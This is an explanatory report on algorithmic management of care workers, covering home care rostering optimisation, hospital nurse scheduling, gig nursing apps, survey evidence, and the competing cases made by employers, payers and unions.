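# Algorithmic management of care workers: whose interests scheduling, task and monitoring software serves

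## What the systems do and who has a stake in them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do, wholly or partly, work that managers used to do, such as setting shifts, assigning tasks, and monitoring, rating, paying or disciplining workers. The term at first referred mainly to ride-hailing and delivery platforms, where an app assigns each job and a worker may never meet a supervisor. Hospitals, home care agencies and warehouses now use such software too. It does not have to involve artificial intelligence. Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues, in *The Algorithmic Management of work and its implications in different contexts*, define algorithmic management as "the use of computer-programmed procedures for the coordination of labour ...", which is broad enough to include a spreadsheet that fills a roster.

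The workers concerned are mainly hospital nurses and home care workers, who help older, ill or disabled people at home with washing, meals, medicines and movement. Decisions about these workers' time also affect clients, the usual word for people who receive home care. A client has breakfast at seven or at ten depending on where her carer's list begins. A payer, which may be a government programme, insurer or local authority, funds the care that the agency or hospital provides and sets its price.

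### Functions and kinds of software

The software has five main functions. Scheduling produces a roster of who works when and, in home care, who visits whom. Task allocation assigns the work within a shift. Monitoring records where people are, what they have finished and how fast. Rating turns those records into a score, a ranking or a pass mark, and pay-setting ties money to them. One product often performs several of these functions, and data collected for one can be used for another. For example, a clock-in that proves a shift took place also shows whether the worker was late.

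Pay-setting is perhaps the least familiar of the five in care. *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces* (Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez, 2024) describes a private hospital in South Africa that sorted its surgeons into tiers by results such as length of stay, infections and pain management, and paid the most efficient a higher fee per patient. The paper's case studies, a joint project of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) and the International Labour Organization, cover logistics and healthcare in Italy, France, India and South Africa, and give the fullest side-by-side account of the two sectors.

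Much of what is called AI in this field is older optimisation software. An optimisation program searches possible rosters or routes for the one that scores best on a formula, called the objective function, while meeting conditions such as legal rest periods. At an Italian mail centre, for example, a program plans each postman's route, which the postmen used to do themselves from their knowledge of the streets. Fixed rules are simpler still. One in a dispatch app at a South African warehouse stops workers from scanning more than 50 parcels into a cage, even when the boxes are small and the cage is half empty.

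Prediction programs use past data to estimate things like how many patients will arrive on Friday night. Language models, the newest kind, read and write text, so they can interpret a request to swap shifts or draft the reply. Products also combine these methods. For example, an optimiser can use a forecast of patient numbers to propose a roster, and a chatbot can explain the roster to staff.

The differences matter in law because, as Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, the EU's AI Act does not cover every tool of this sort, particularly those outside its definition of AI. The differences matter less to the worker, since a nurse who loses a rest day is no better off if a simple rule removed it rather than AI.

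### Three working days

Home care is the hardest of the three settings to document. Rani and colleagues found that algorithmic management in healthcare outside digital labour platforms was either limited or poorly recorded, so the day sketched here shows a typical arrangement rather than one observed at a particular agency.

A carer gets her day's visits as a list on her phone. The agency's program builds the list from each client's address and care plan, the visit length the payer has authorised, the carers' skills and contracted hours, and estimated travel times. It puts the visits in order and gives each a start time and a number of minutes, such as thirty to wash and dress one client, then fifteen to help another across town with medicines. The carer taps in when she arrives and out when she leaves. US law requires this record, known as electronic visit verification, for much of the care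 funded by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. A coordinator in the office can move a visit or send someone else, and the carer can ring to ask for a change. But neither can usually extend a thirty-minute visit to forty, because the payer set its length before the program ran.

The nearest recorded case comes from a South African health charity. Its staff clocked on with a fingerprint pad or a web link, and it used location-based apps to measure the performance of vaccination teams in remote villages. The charity depended on international donors and brought in the tracking to improve its reports to them, so the wish to monitor came at least partly from them.

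The clearest example for hospital staff is a French general hospital of about 1,800 beds. Its system follows every emergency patient from admission to discharge and combines the hospital's records with data on weather, traffic and local events to forecast hourly pressure on the emergency department several days ahead, with an accuracy above 90 per cent. It then proposes a staff schedule based on the forecast and on people's shift patterns and personal constraints. Managers make the decision. The general manager told the researchers that the hospital used to replace anyone on leave immediately, whereas "now, we can see if they are really needed or not", and that on a quiet day it could give staff time off to recover. The system therefore affects which shifts a nurse works, whether an absent colleague is replaced, and sometimes whether she can finish early. She can state her constraints beforehand,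 but she has to persuade a manager to change the schedule.

A picker in a private grocery warehouse in India first identifies herself to a handheld scanner. The device uses the order, the location of each item and every scan she makes to show her the next item to fetch and a running measure of her productivity. In the company's central warehouse, a human allocator still splits big orders into tasks, using his knowledge of the pickers. In its local warehouses, software has replaced the allocator. Supervisors see the productivity figures in real time. Pickers who fall below the minimum productivity level go for retraining, and the best performers get monthly recognition. The company's software could also generate shift schedules, but managers often chose to set the shifts themselves.

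A picker can change very little, which becomes a serious problem when the device is wrong. One South African warehouse driver described a scanner that called for 100 items when the order was for ten. Security then treated the surplus as possible theft by him.

Similar tools had quite different effects from country to country in these studies. Monitoring tied to punishment was evident in South Africa and much less so in Italy and France. The researchers link this difference partly to law and partly to many of the European tools still being pilots. It may also reflect how the interviews were done. Supervisors sat in on those at the Italian robotic warehouse, so workers' reports there of less fatigue and plenty of autonomy deserve some caution.

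### What each party wants

An employer wants every shift and visit covered at the lowest cost in wages and travel, staff who do not leave, and records that satisfy the payer. Workers want hours they can plan around and live on, pay for the time the job really takes, a bearable pace and some say in how they do the work. Patients want enough time with someone competent, at a sensible hour, and preferably with the same few people (continuity of care). The payer wants proof that the care it bought took place, and it wants to keep the price down. Some of these parties overlap, as when a public hospital and its payer are arms of one government. A private home care agency, by contrast, depends for its income on the difference between the payer's price and its own wage bill.

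The people with a stake in these systems share many interests. A missed visit harms all of them, and so does an hour lost in traffic. At a second French hospital, emergency doctors had been spending about two and a half hours a day looking for free beds, and prediction software cut that time. *Algorithmic Management in the Healthcare Sector* (Bisaschi, Calderoni and colleagues, 2025) reports shorter emergency waits and less stress among staff in the French cases.

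Problems start with slack in the schedule, such as the twenty minutes between two home visits, which neither the agency nor the payer wants to pay for. *Job Quality and Digitalisation* describes how, as a result, continuous working days break up into short, irregular stretches of paid time with unpaid time in between. Those same twenty minutes allow a carer to stay with a client when something is wrong. The same problem arises with the absent nurse at the French hospital. Leaving the post empty saves a shift and harms no one if the forecast is right, but if it is wrong, the nurses on duty and their patients bear the consequences.

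The parties also have different interests in the data. A location record that reassures a payer also shows where the worker has been all day. At a private hospital chain in India, a dashboard shows senior managers the revenue each doctor generates, and the marketing team can use patient data to identify people who decided against recommended surgery. The doctors could not see their own figures and did not know they were being collected. It is hard to argue that this use of the data was designed around the patient.

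### Why care is not parcels

Scanning a jar records nearly everything that matters about picking it off a shelf, but a care visit record shows only when the carer arrived and left and which tasks were ticked off. It doesn't show that the carer noticed the fridge was still full from last week, or spent ten minutes coaxing a frightened man into the shower. If a program counts only what a device can record, time spent on this other work looks like waste. Some doctors at the Indian private hospital had a related concern. They were reluctant to update its digital records because they felt that doing so could reduce their engagement with patients.

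Patients also have a stake in these systems. A carer who hurries may leave someone without a tablet or unsteady on the stairs, which is more serious than a warehouse picker sending the wrong jar. Patients' needs also change the work as it happens. A client with dementia may need twice as long on Tuesday as on Monday, for reasons that aren't in the care plan.

Warehouses still belong in the comparison because they have the longest record of measured work rates, such as items picked per hour. Wood's *Algorithmic Management* (2021) names warehousing and platform work as the settings researchers have studied in most detail. Warehouse evidence is therefore the starting point for understanding how years of measured pace affect workers, including through injuries. It can inform the worker's side of the question in care, but it doesn't cover the effects on patients.

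### How common the systems are

Published figures range from 10 per cent to 90 per cent, mostly because researchers asked different people different questions. The highest figures come from managers. Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, surveyed more than 6,000 firms in six countries for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises the results. The European Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026 also surveyed companies, but only small, medium-sized and "mid-cap" ones, according to EUbusiness's *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026).

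In other surveys, the respondents were workers. The Joint Research Centre's *The rise of digital monitoring and algorithmic management of work* (2023) draws on face-to-face interviews in workers' own homes in Germany and Spain. The Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) uses a larger follow-up survey covering every member state. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from Eurofound, the EU agency for working conditions, uses a separate survey of employees.

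| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Firm has at least one tool: US 90%, average of France, Germany, Italy and Spain 79%, Japan 40% |
| Flash Eurobarometer, October 2026, via EUbusiness | Small, medium-sized and mid-cap EU companies | 42% use AI or algorithmic management; 21% more plan to |
| Joint Research Centre, 2021–22 | 3,000 people aged 16–64 in Germany, 4,000 in Spain | Shifts or hours allocated automatically: over 10% of workers in Germany, almost 20% in Spain |
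| Joint Research Centre, 2024–25 | Workers in all EU states | Schedules set automatically 24%; tasks 21% |
| Eurofound, 2024 data | EU employees | Program sets hours 10%, allocates tasks 18%, monitors performance 19% |

A manager who answers yes in the OECD survey is reporting that the firm provides a tool, which may not cover every employee. The OECD's definition is also very broad. It lists 15 uses, from allocating schedules to keeping a performance leaderboard, and includes merely collecting worker data, so a firm with electronic timesheets could qualify.

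The Eurobarometer figure needs care for a different reason, because it combines algorithmic management with AI of any sort, including customer service chatbots. Reports of the survey also put performance monitoring at 36 per cent and logistics, planning and staff scheduling at 30 per cent. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) gives these as shares of the companies that already use the tools. That must be right, because customer service, at 47 per cent, would otherwise exceed the 42 per cent of companies that use the tools at all. So only about 15 per cent of all the companies surveyed use the tools to monitor performance, and about 13 per cent use them for logistics, planning and scheduling.

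Surveys disagree about how many workers have their hours set by software, with 24 per cent reporting it in one and 10 per cent in another. The European Parliament's research service has noted such inconsistencies (EPRS, 2025). Wording may explain part of the gap. In Germany and Spain, the JRC asked about tools that allocate or communicate a roster, so someone whose manager wrote the roster and sent it through an app could have answered yes. If the later survey, which found 24 per cent, kept that phrasing, its figure probably overstates how many workers have their hours decided by software. On care, the same survey places health among the sectors with high levels of automated direction, behind transport.

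In the Eurobarometer, 90 per cent of companies said that people make the final decision, and they described only 2 per cent of decisions as fully automated. Yet when the OECD asked managers who use these tools what worried them, the most common answer, from 28 per cent, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision.

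## The case made by employers and payers: more care from scarce staff

Employers and payers base their case on a shortage of carers. About 500,000 people in England were waiting for home care and 28 per cent of home care staff were leaving every year, according to figures collected in McDermott's *Home Care Optimisation* (2024), written for Health Innovation West of England, a regional health service body. In Australia, ISCRR's *Hidden Hazards* (2026), a summary of research on migrant carers, links growing demand and staff shortages to a greater reliance on migrant workers. An agency that cannot recruit can provide more care only by changing how it uses the carers it has.

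### Lost hours, slow rosters and public money

Travel is the obvious place to look for extra hours. McDermott cites the trade association's figure that British home care workers drive four million miles a day. *A Decision Support System for daily scheduling and routing* (2024) repeats a 2015 estimate of nearly eight billion miles a year for the United States. Future Care Capital, a British charity, calculated that sixteen home care providers in Torbay, on the south-west coast of England, drive more than 350,000 miles a year, which at 20 miles an hour takes 472 working weeks. That is roughly nine full-time jobs between them, and no route plan can remove all of that travel. Better routes would help in a compact area like this but would be unlikely to end a shortage.

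McDermott argues that the usual estimate of a shortage of 165,000 care workers holds only if agencies go on using their staff badly. From one day's data from six providers, he estimates that 35 per cent of staff capacity was unused. He adds that in home care "inefficiency is paid for by the care workers", since many of them earn nothing for the gaps between visits. The common argument that travel wastes paid time is therefore true only where the agency pays for travel.

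Making rosters by hand also takes time. In a case study by the software company AlayaCare, the operations manager of Absolute Care & Health, an Australian provider, says her team needed about three days to schedule the coming week. A consultant told Carlsen (2023), in *Data based route planning in home care*, that the knowledge needed for planning in Danish municipalities was in people's heads, on sticky notes and in spreadsheets. If an agency loses the person who knows which client hates early visits, it has to find out again.

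Rosters made this way can also serve clients poorly. Health Innovation West of England found that providers often scheduled too little travel time. In one example McDermott gives, a client was due to see nine different workers between Monday and Friday. Start times varied by up to four hours, and carers cut some visits short. Some clients already have little of the continuity of care that critics fear software will destroy.

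Employers also say that software is fairer because it applies one rule to everyone. A coordinator with a spreadsheet can give her friends the good shifts, and a colleague who suspects it has trouble proving it. Rules do vary when people apply them. When researchers asked managers and clerks at Toronto's city-run care homes how seniority affected shifts, the answers differed from home to home and sometimes within one home. Such inconsistency is less serious than favouritism, but it can let favouritism go unnoticed.

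Software can also give payers the proof they want of visits their own staff don't see. Sugue (2026) reports in *Southern Cross Care picks TechnologyOne for aged care* that Australian aged care providers face tighter expectations on reporting and transparency after recent reforms. In *How one Trust increased home care capacity without additional recruitment*, a case study by the vendor CareLineLive, a health trust values being able to see when each carer arrived and left, so it can check that clients got their allotted time. Payers also argue that such records deter fraud.

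### How a program builds a home care roster

Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning, call the task the home healthcare routing and scheduling problem. In *A unified formulation for home healthcare routing and scheduling problems*, Ceschia, Da Ros and colleagues (2025) merged many earlier versions of the problem into a single model of one working day.

The scheduling program uses addresses, visit lengths, skills, shifts and travel times. Each visit also has a time window in which it should begin, and each carer has a starting point and perhaps a lunch break. The program then decides who visits whom, and in what order.

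Once the software has put the visits in order, it calculates when each one starts by taking the previous visit's start time and adding that visit's length, the travel time and any waiting. A carer who begins a 30-minute visit at 7:00 and then drives for 12 minutes arrives at the next client's home at 7:42. If that client's window opens at 8:00, she waits 18 minutes.

Some conditions are hard constraints, which every roster must meet. In this model, a carer must have the right qualification, and certain carers can never be assigned to certain clients, such as a nurse with a cat allergy to a client with cats. Most other factors count as penalties. The objective function adds up ten penalties, each multiplied by a weight, and the program looks for the roster with the smallest total.

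| Cost in the formula | Whom it affects, on Ceschia and colleagues' description |
|---|---|
| Travel time | The agency, through fuel and unproductive time |
| Total lateness, and the longest single delay | Clients |
| Overtime | The agency, through higher pay rates, and carers, through fatigue |
| Waiting at clients' homes | The agency, through unproductive hours |
| Longest idle time of any carer | The agency and carers |
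| Unequal working time between carers | Carers |
| Visits by someone other than a preferred carer | Clients |
| Missed lunch breaks | Carers |
| Postponed visits to lower-priority clients | Clients |

Ceschia and colleagues let whoever prepares the input file set the weights, because organisations have different priorities. The formula penalises a missed lunch break but does not rule it out, so with a low enough weight the program will propose a day without lunch if that saves enough driving. The formula leaves out carers' pay. It also leaves out continuity over several weeks, because the model covers a single day, although a client's list of preferred carers partly makes up for that.

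Finding the best route for one carer is easy for a computer. *Are nurses wasting their time on the road?*, a University of Southampton briefing, explains that fourteen patients can be visited in about 87 billion different orders, yet a laptop can find the shortest in milliseconds. Planning for a team is much harder because the program must also divide the patients among the carers. Twenty visits can be shared among five carers in about 95 trillion ways, even before considering the order of visits or the time windows. Exact methods can rule out huge groups of bad rosters without checking each one, but the time they need can still grow very quickly.

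Programs for large cases therefore look for a good roster rather than the best one. A typical program starts with any workable roster, moves a visit from one carer to another or swaps two visits, and keeps the change if the total falls. Some also accept an occasional change for the worse, to avoid getting stuck. *Joint Optimization of Service Routing and Scheduling in Home Health Care* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025) tested such a method. It came close to the best possible answer on small cases and handled large ones better than CPLEX, a commercial exact solver. Planning for variable travel and visit times also gave better results than assuming fixed ones. So nobody usually knows how far a large roster is from the best one, and a coordinator who thinks they have spotted a better swap may well be right.

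### Two rosters for four clients

A small example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose carer A regularly visits clients 1 and 2, carer B regularly visits clients 3 and 4, and each visit lasts 45 minutes. Roster X reduces driving by sending A to clients 1, 3 and 4 and B to client 2. Roster Y keeps all four clients with their regular carers.

| | Roster X | Roster Y |
|---|---|---|
| Travel, both carers together | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
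| Visits by an unfamiliar carer | 3 | 0 |
| Visit hours: A, B | 2.25, 0.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Gap in paid hours between A and B | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total cost | 30 + 3c + 1.5f | 50 |

The total is in minutes of travel, so the weight c is the number of extra minutes the agency will accept to avoid one unfamiliar visit, and f is the number it will accept to narrow the gap between the two carers' paid visit time by one hour. The program chooses Y only if 30 + 3c + 1.5f is more than 50, so 3c + 1.5f must be more than 20.

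If both weights are zero, X wins by 20 minutes. If c is 5 and f is zero, X's total is 45 and it still wins. If f then rises to 4, X's total is 51 and the program switches to Y, although the clients, carers and roads are the same.

If the agency instead pays only for visits, its wage bill is the same under both rosters, because each contains three hours of visits. The carers together work three and a half hours under X and three hours and 50 minutes under Y, so the paid share of their time falls from 86 to 78 per cent. In effect, they give 20 minutes of their own time so that clients can see a familiar face. Carer B's paid visit time doubles under Y, while A's falls by 45 minutes, so A may well prefer X.

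If the agency also pays for travel, the extra 20 minutes add nearly 10 per cent to its wages for these visits. A payer that buys care by the visit spends the same on either roster unless it agrees to a higher price. The employers' argument about waste is also weaker where travel is unpaid, because shorter routes first save the carer's time, and the agency gains mainly by filling the freed minutes with more visits or by paying less mileage.

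Some researchers replace weights with a strict order of priorities. A program that puts continuity first would choose Y even if it added two hours of driving. Kieu, Do and To compared the two approaches in *Continuity-First Lexicographic Optimization for Home-Care Resource Allocation* (2026), using 48 artificial cases with 30 or 40 patients and 10 to 25 carers. In an older weighted formula, a good match between carer and task could make up for overtime or an extra unfamiliar carer. Their own program minimised extra carers first, then overtime, and only then looked for good matches.

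The strict order reduced both extra carers and overtime in 42 of the 48 cases and increased neither in the other six. The quality of the matches fell in every case, by a median of 6.3 per cent. In 36 cases, every roster that was best under the weighted formula had worse continuity and more overtime than the strict order produced. Even multiplying the formula's two penalties by eight gave the same result as the strict order in only 25 cases. A shortage of carers therefore did not explain much of the discontinuity in these cases, because the same carers could have provided better continuity under a different formula. However, the model leaves out travel, and in the example with carers A and B, continuity required extra travel. Leaving out travel also makes the problem easier to solve, and on a similar set of cases commercial solvers typically found the exact answer in under a second.

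### Rostering nurses

In a hospital or care home the patients are all in one building, so there are no routes to plan. The difficulty is having enough qualified people on every shift, day and night, for weeks at a time. Most of the constraints concern the sequence of shifts each nurse works. Large hospital groups now have software for this, such as Timpani at the American chain HCA, but a smaller project in Toronto shows more clearly how such software works.

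In *Optimization Helps Scheduling Nursing Staff at the Long-Term Care Homes*, Anderson, Bodur and colleagues (2021) describe a spreadsheet tool they built to schedule part-time nursing staff. A nurse could not start a shift within 11 hours of another or work more than ten shifts in two weeks, and senior staff had priority for shifts. Staff gave each shift they could work a score from 1 to 3. The program found the schedules that filled the most shifts and, among those, chose the one with the highest total score.

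That order puts the employer's need for cover ahead of the nurse's wishes. This seldom made a difference, but in one group of five part-timers, which was too small to meet demand, only 54 per cent of the allocated shifts were first choices.

The researchers ran three pilots in a 391-bed home with about 90 staff. Making a schedule had taken up to tens of hours over two weeks, but most now took less than 15 minutes. On average, staff had given the top score to more than 94 per cent of the shifts they were allocated. This figure is less impressive because staff at first gave most shifts the top score, possibly for fear that a low one would cost them work. The city had also hoped to reduce absence, which affected over 12.5 per cent of assigned shifts in 2016, but the homes did not collect absence data systematically, so nobody could tell whether it fell.

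The tool was modestly useful in answering the charge of favouritism. If a nurse offered to work a shift and did not get it, the schedule showed a code for the reason, such as the rest rule, the weekend limit or a colleague with a better claim. The researchers had to define the seniority rules precisely before programming them, and managers could then see how those rules affected junior staff.

The pilots also show why approximation is necessary. With groups of 19 to 22 nurses, an exact method running on a commercial solver had left more than 85 per cent of shifts unfilled when it reached its time limit, while the approximate method filled them all.

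### How large the gains are

Evidence from working services is mostly about time saved in the office. Toronto is the best documented case, but two other services also report savings. Salivio (2026) reports in *Gadali named Microsoft global finalist for aged care AI* that ECH, an Australian aged care provider, halved the time it spent rescheduling in the mornings after it adopted a tool built with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A manager in the Norwegian municipality of Ringsaker says on the website of the software company Visma that route planning software freed between half and one full-time post. Both figures come from the organisations involved and neither has a comparison group, but they are plausible given how tedious the work is by hand. Whether carers or clients benefit depends on how the office uses the time saved.

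The large travel savings are modelled estimates. Health Innovation West of England ran a trial in Bristol and Cornwall from March 2022 to May 2023 with software from Procomp, a Finnish company. McDermott reports the modelled effect of replanning one week of visits, which involved 2,480 miles of driving under the existing plans. If visits could start up to 45 minutes earlier or later, mileage would fall by 33 per cent and capacity would rise by about 20 per cent. If clients accepted a broad period such as "morning" or "tea", mileage would fall by 39 per cent and capacity would rise by about 34 per cent.

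The second model saves only 168 more miles than the first, yet it adds far more capacity. Much of that gain therefore seems to come from clients giving up fixed visit times, which lets the agency spread the morning rush over more of the day. Both models include the full travel time, so carers would no longer need to cut visits short, and this alone restored 47 hours of care in the week. Clients may or may not prefer a full half-hour at ten to a hurried twenty minutes at eight.

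The same data suggest another possible saving, from sending two carers to fewer visits. Between 40 and 50 per cent of visits involved two carers, compared with 3 per cent in Finland. If 45 per cent is typical and all visits are equally long, reaching the Finnish level would cut the carer time needed by about 29 per cent, as much as many of the savings claimed for route planning. Mileage data can't show whether one carer could safely lift and wash those clients, which is a clinical question.

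Other models also support this case, with some caveats. Satalia, which plans routes for delivery companies such as Tesco, analysed one home care provider's data and found that travel time could be cut by up to 46 per cent, according to Future Care Capital. The project then set an initial target of 12 per cent, so its organisers evidently did not expect to achieve most of that saving straight away. Less travel also does not always mean more care. In simulations reported by *Task-splitting in home healthcare routing and scheduling* (2024), the share of working time spent on patients was on average 8.5 percentage points lower when a program minimised travel time than when it minimised operating costs. This is probably because minimising travel alone ignores the time workers spend waiting.

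Vendors' figures are harder to use. Health Innovation West of England relays Procomp's results from Finland and the Benelux countries, which include up to 40 per cent less mileage with no reduction in care. Timefold, which sells route optimisation software, advertises 28 per cent less travel, but its customers range from telecoms to pest control. Public programmes can also be difficult to interpret. Socitm's *Home care optimisation* describes how the council in Dorset pooled capacity across providers, placed clients faster and used some virtual visits, so better routes could explain only part of any improvement.

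The argument is also weak where it links efficiency to better care and better pay. *From Operations to Elderly Care Outcomes* (Farhang Pazhooh and Parvaresh, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found that research on planning care for older people concentrates on processes such as staff routing and seldom connects them to patients' health. Supporters of care apps in New Zealand have claimed that lower overheads would allow wages to rise. *Home support work in NZ is already insecure and underpaid*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, reports that their interviews did not support the claims of efficiency and empowerment.

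### What managers themselves say

*Caring with Algorithms*, a University of Sydney thesis, finds that Australian home care managers justify the software by citing efficiency, the needs of workforce management and quality of care. It also examines risk-assessment programs, which managers use under pressure from regulation and the labour market. *Algorithmically Managing Risk and the Risk of Managing Algorithms in Australian Homecare* (2026) studies how such systems change managers' understanding of risk.

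Managers who must answer to a regulator for missed visits have good reason to want early warnings and a record of what their staff did. This helps to explain why an agency might buy a system that saves it little. The managers' reasons for adopting the software seem sincere, but they cannot show that care improved afterwards.

Managers in other industries also see benefits. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of those who used algorithmic management said it improved their decisions, mainly because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* also reports that managers often felt more satisfied with their own jobs. Yet nearly two-thirds of users had at least one concern. Besides the worry about accountability, 27 per cent said they could not easily follow the software's logic, and the same share said it did not adequately protect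 workers' health.

Managers disagreed most sharply about fairness. American managers commonly believed the tools made decisions less biased. Managers in Europe and Japan were more likely to think the tools made no difference or increased bias, and their views give little support to the claim that software eliminates favouritism.

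## The case made by unions and labour researchers: costs and risk moved onto workers

Unions and labour researchers accept much of what employers say about waste. Care work involves a lot of driving, waiting and cancelled shifts. They complain that software often makes it easier for employers to stop paying for this lost time but does not reduce it.

Unions and labour researchers argue that apps let employers buy care work one visit at a time. Booking someone by telephone takes about as much effort for one visit as for a week of shifts, so an employer has a reason to book the whole week. An app can find, book, clock in and pay a worker for a single visit at almost no extra cost. It also collects information such as her location, her punctuality and the pay she last accepted, while she can't see how it ranks her or what the facility pays for her work. That makes it hard for her to bargain.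 The employer can then pay only for the time it uses, and the worker goes unpaid for the rest: the drive between clients, the empty hour before the next visit, and the morning she kept free for a shift that the hospital cancelled.

The argument is about bargaining power, so better software alone wouldn't settle it. *When ‘Bossware’ Manages Workers* (2025), a policy agenda from the US National Employment Law Project, calls for new laws on software that monitors and manages workers. But it describes strong unions and worker organisations as the best remedy, and public policy as one tool among many.

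### Six mechanisms of control

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews research from many industries and identifies six ways employers use algorithms to control workers. Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding. Supervisors did all of this before computers, but software can do it continuously, and workers find it harder to see how it is done.

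Restricting means limiting what a worker can see or do. Rodríguez-Modroño and Medina-Calvo (2026), in *Regimes of socio-technical control in Spanish care platform work*, describe platforms where a carer can create a profile but can't contact families until she pays a subscription. Recommending means steering a choice that formally remains the worker's. One Spanish app suggested a rate of €9.50 for the month. On another, a carer who raised her price stopped getting offers, and she could not tell whether the platform had penalised her or families had found her too expensive.

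Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores platforms on working conditions, describes American elder care apps that track a worker's location and alert her if she is too far away to reach the next client on time. ShiftMed, a nursing app, gives each worker a reliability score based on how many shifts she completes, how early she cancels and whether she stays late. *Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Spilda, 2024) reports that staying late can lower the score. This discourages nurses from staying with patients who still need them.

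Replacing means removing a worker and giving her shifts to someone else. Wells and Spilda interviewed a nursing assistant in Oregon who got a hernia while moving a patient and had to leave. The app company, Clipboard Health, paid her nothing for that shift, saying she had walked out, and suspended her account for two weeks. Rewarding means giving some workers better terms. One Spanish platform ranks its workers from bronze to diamond and takes up to five or six euros from each job a bronze worker does.

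### How a gig nursing app fills a shift

Gig nursing apps combine all six mechanisms. Nurses and nursing assistants use them to take single shifts in hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities. ShiftMed employs its workers, but ShiftKey, Clipboard Health and CareRev have mostly treated theirs as independent contractors. In the United States, independent contractors generally have no right to a minimum wage, overtime, sick pay or unemployment insurance. Wells and Spilda interviewed 29 people who had used these four apps for a study for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank. Both also worked on *Uber for Nursing*, a follow-up the AI Now Institute published in April 2026.

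A worker first uploads her licence, vaccination record and test results, and there is no interview. A facility posts a shift, often of six, eight or twelve hours, and may use software to choose the rate, such as a CareRev program that recommends hourly rates based on demand and past performance. The worker sees a list of shifts on her phone, but another worker in the same city with the same preferences may see different shifts at different rates.

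On some apps, workers have to bid for shifts. In April 2026, Clipboard Health's "Quick Bid" auctions lasted five minutes. Bids were private, the lowest bid won, and the winner could not cancel. The company promised to pay the winner at least the rate she had bid.

Suppose three nursing assistants would work a shift for no less than $18, $20 and $23 an hour. If the facility posts a rate of $22, whoever accepts first earns $22. In a private auction, they can't see each other's bids, so the one who would accept $18 might bid $19 to be safe and give up 90 cents an hour, because $19.90 would also have won.

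After the software approves a worker, it notifies her and the facility, although some hospitals choose among the applicants themselves. She must agree to location tracking on her way to work, and she clocks in and out on her phone. If the signal is poor, she may lose pay for time she has worked. The facility then rates her attendance, punctuality and performance, and the app company calculates its own score. On ShiftMed, a high score gives earlier access to shifts, and a low one can lead to suspension. Workers suspect that low scores also bring lower pay offers, but Wells and Spilda do not confirm this.

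The cancellation rules favour the facility. If a hospital cancels a CareRev shift more than two hours before it starts, the nurse gets nothing. If it cancels later, she sometimes gets two to four hours' pay. A hospital can also send her home early and pay only for the hours she worked. Dana, a nurse in St Louis (the researchers changed the names), arranges childcare and then wakes at five to find out whether she still has a shift. If she cancels late herself, her rating falls and she may lose access to later shifts. The nursing assistant in Oregon once went to work with Covid-19 because she couldn't find a way to cancel without losing attendance points, and the facility refused to cancel the shift for her.

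Workers pay fees as well. In 2024, ShiftKey charged them about $6 a shift: $3.67 as a "safety fee" for background checks and similar costs, $2.14 for accident insurance and $0.21 for malpractice insurance. Workers who wanted immediate payment paid another $2. CareRev and Clipboard Health also required workers to cover any losses they caused the company or the facility, and to take disputes to private arbitration instead of court.

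### What the work pays

The advertised rates are often good. The gig nursing assistants in the interviews reported an average of $22 an hour and the nurses $59, compared with national averages of $18.33 and $45.42 for employed staff. Those premiums, of about 20 and 30 per cent, have to cover uniforms, equipment, sick days and the employer's share of payroll tax, which contractors must pay themselves.

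The premium also has to cover cancellations. If facilities cancel one in six of a nursing assistant's shifts without pay, her $22 an hour falls to $18.33 for each hour she kept free, which removes the whole premium before any other cost. The interviews don't show how often facilities cancel, so this is a break-even calculation, not an estimate of what workers earn.

Wells and Spilda also describe a ShiftKey worker, Ashley, who averages $23 an hour but takes home roughly $13. Fees account for little of the difference, since even on a six-hour shift, $6 in fees and $2 for immediate payment come to $1.33 an hour. Tax and travel may make up much of the rest, but they give no breakdown, so her case is weak evidence for general claims about app pay.

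The legal scholar Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for pay that a company sets worker by worker, using personal data and formulas that keep changing. Suppose one nurse has accepted every shift offered to her at $45 an hour, while a colleague refuses anything under $55. A program that learns from their choices could offer them $45 and $55 for the same night on the same ward. The nurse who needs the money more, and so refuses less, would earn less, and neither nurse would know unless they compared offers.

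The evidence that nursing apps use personal data to set each worker's pay is incomplete. The apps pay people different rates for the same work, but auctions alone would produce that without personal data. Hospitals say openly that they vary rates with demand, which is different from varying them by person. Wells and Spilda suggest that apps may use a worker's past bids or her debts to set pay. They show that a company would have a reason to do this, but not that any nursing app does.

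Software that varies shift pay with demand can hold pay down. One administrator quoted by the AI Now Institute said that without such software, "we would probably blanket a pay increase for whoever picked up a shift". The facility saves money because fewer people get the increase.

### What the interviews can and cannot show

Of the 29 workers, 14 said they could not live on app income alone, and 13 reported taking excessive risks with their own health and safety. Nearly all were frustrated by the lack of supervision. Yet 19 planned to continue because they liked the job overall.

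These numbers describe only the people interviewed and can't be used to estimate rates among gig nurses in general. The researchers found them through LinkedIn and personal contacts and paid them a small sum. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. On the other hand, Fairwork required at least three months on a platform, which excluded anyone who had a bad start and quit early. Fairwork says interviews can show that a problem exists but not how often it occurs. Some details are also uncertain, since Fairwork's account says the Oregon worker had appendicitis rather than a hernia.

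The interviews are more convincing where documents support them, because anyone can check a fee, an auction rule or a contract clause without knowing how typical the interviewees are. The interviews are least convincing on how the software ranks people, because the workers could only guess at that.

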